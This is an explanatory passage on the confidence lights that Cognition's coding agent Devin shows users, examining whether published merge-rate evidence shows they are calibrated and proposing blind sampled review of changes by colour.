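The evaluations above come from outside the agent, but Devin, Cognition's coding agent, gives users its own assessment as a green, yellow or red light. Cognition introduced the lights in May 2025 (*Devin 2.1*, 2025). Devin shows one at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. Users can also get lights for a list of issues without starting work on any of them, then assign only the most promising.

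The lights are coarse probabilities of success, although Cognition doesn't publish the range for each colour. They also control what Devin does. If the light isn't green, Devin asks questions to improve its understanding, and it waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan. This resembles the rule for acting or asking, with one threshold that Cognition has set for all its customers, however serious a failure would be for them.

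The only published evidence that the lights predict success is Cognition's finding that work rated green was twice as likely as work rated red to end in a merged pull request, which is a proposed change that the user accepts. This ratio suggests that the lights have some discrimination, but it doesn't show whether they are calibrated, because green and red could have merge rates of 90 and 45 percent, or of 20 and 10 percent.

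The overall merge rate would narrow this down. The software review site G2 lists a vendor figure of about 67 percent, up from about 34 percent. Assuming the rate for yellow is between the other two, the rate for green was between 34 and 68 percent if the overall rate was 34 percent when Cognition calculated the ratio, and between 67 and 100 percent if it was 67 percent. A user who needs a 75 percent chance of success would need to check all green work in the first case, but perhaps not in the second. The students in the alarm experiments could make this decision because the researchers told them how often each colour was right.

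Cognition also doesn't give the counts behind the ratio or say which of a session's several lights it used. A green light may make users more willing to accept a change, which would raise the merge rate for green even if the work were no better.

Merging is an imperfect measure of success. In *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer*, Cognition notes that a session can be useful even if the user merges nothing. Mendral, whose agent also labels some of its changes "high-confidence", looked into a customer that had merged only 1 of 14 such changes. It expected to find that the agent was overconfident, but after reading three of the rejected changes, it concluded that the merge rate doesn't measure accuracy. Three changes are a small sample, and Mendral has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent.

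User ratings are too rare to solve the problem. Mendral received only 70 from 35,305 completed sessions. A vendor could instead have engineers review a random sample of changes for each colour, without knowing the colour, and publish how many were correct. Users could then judge whether green changes are correct often enough for their own work.
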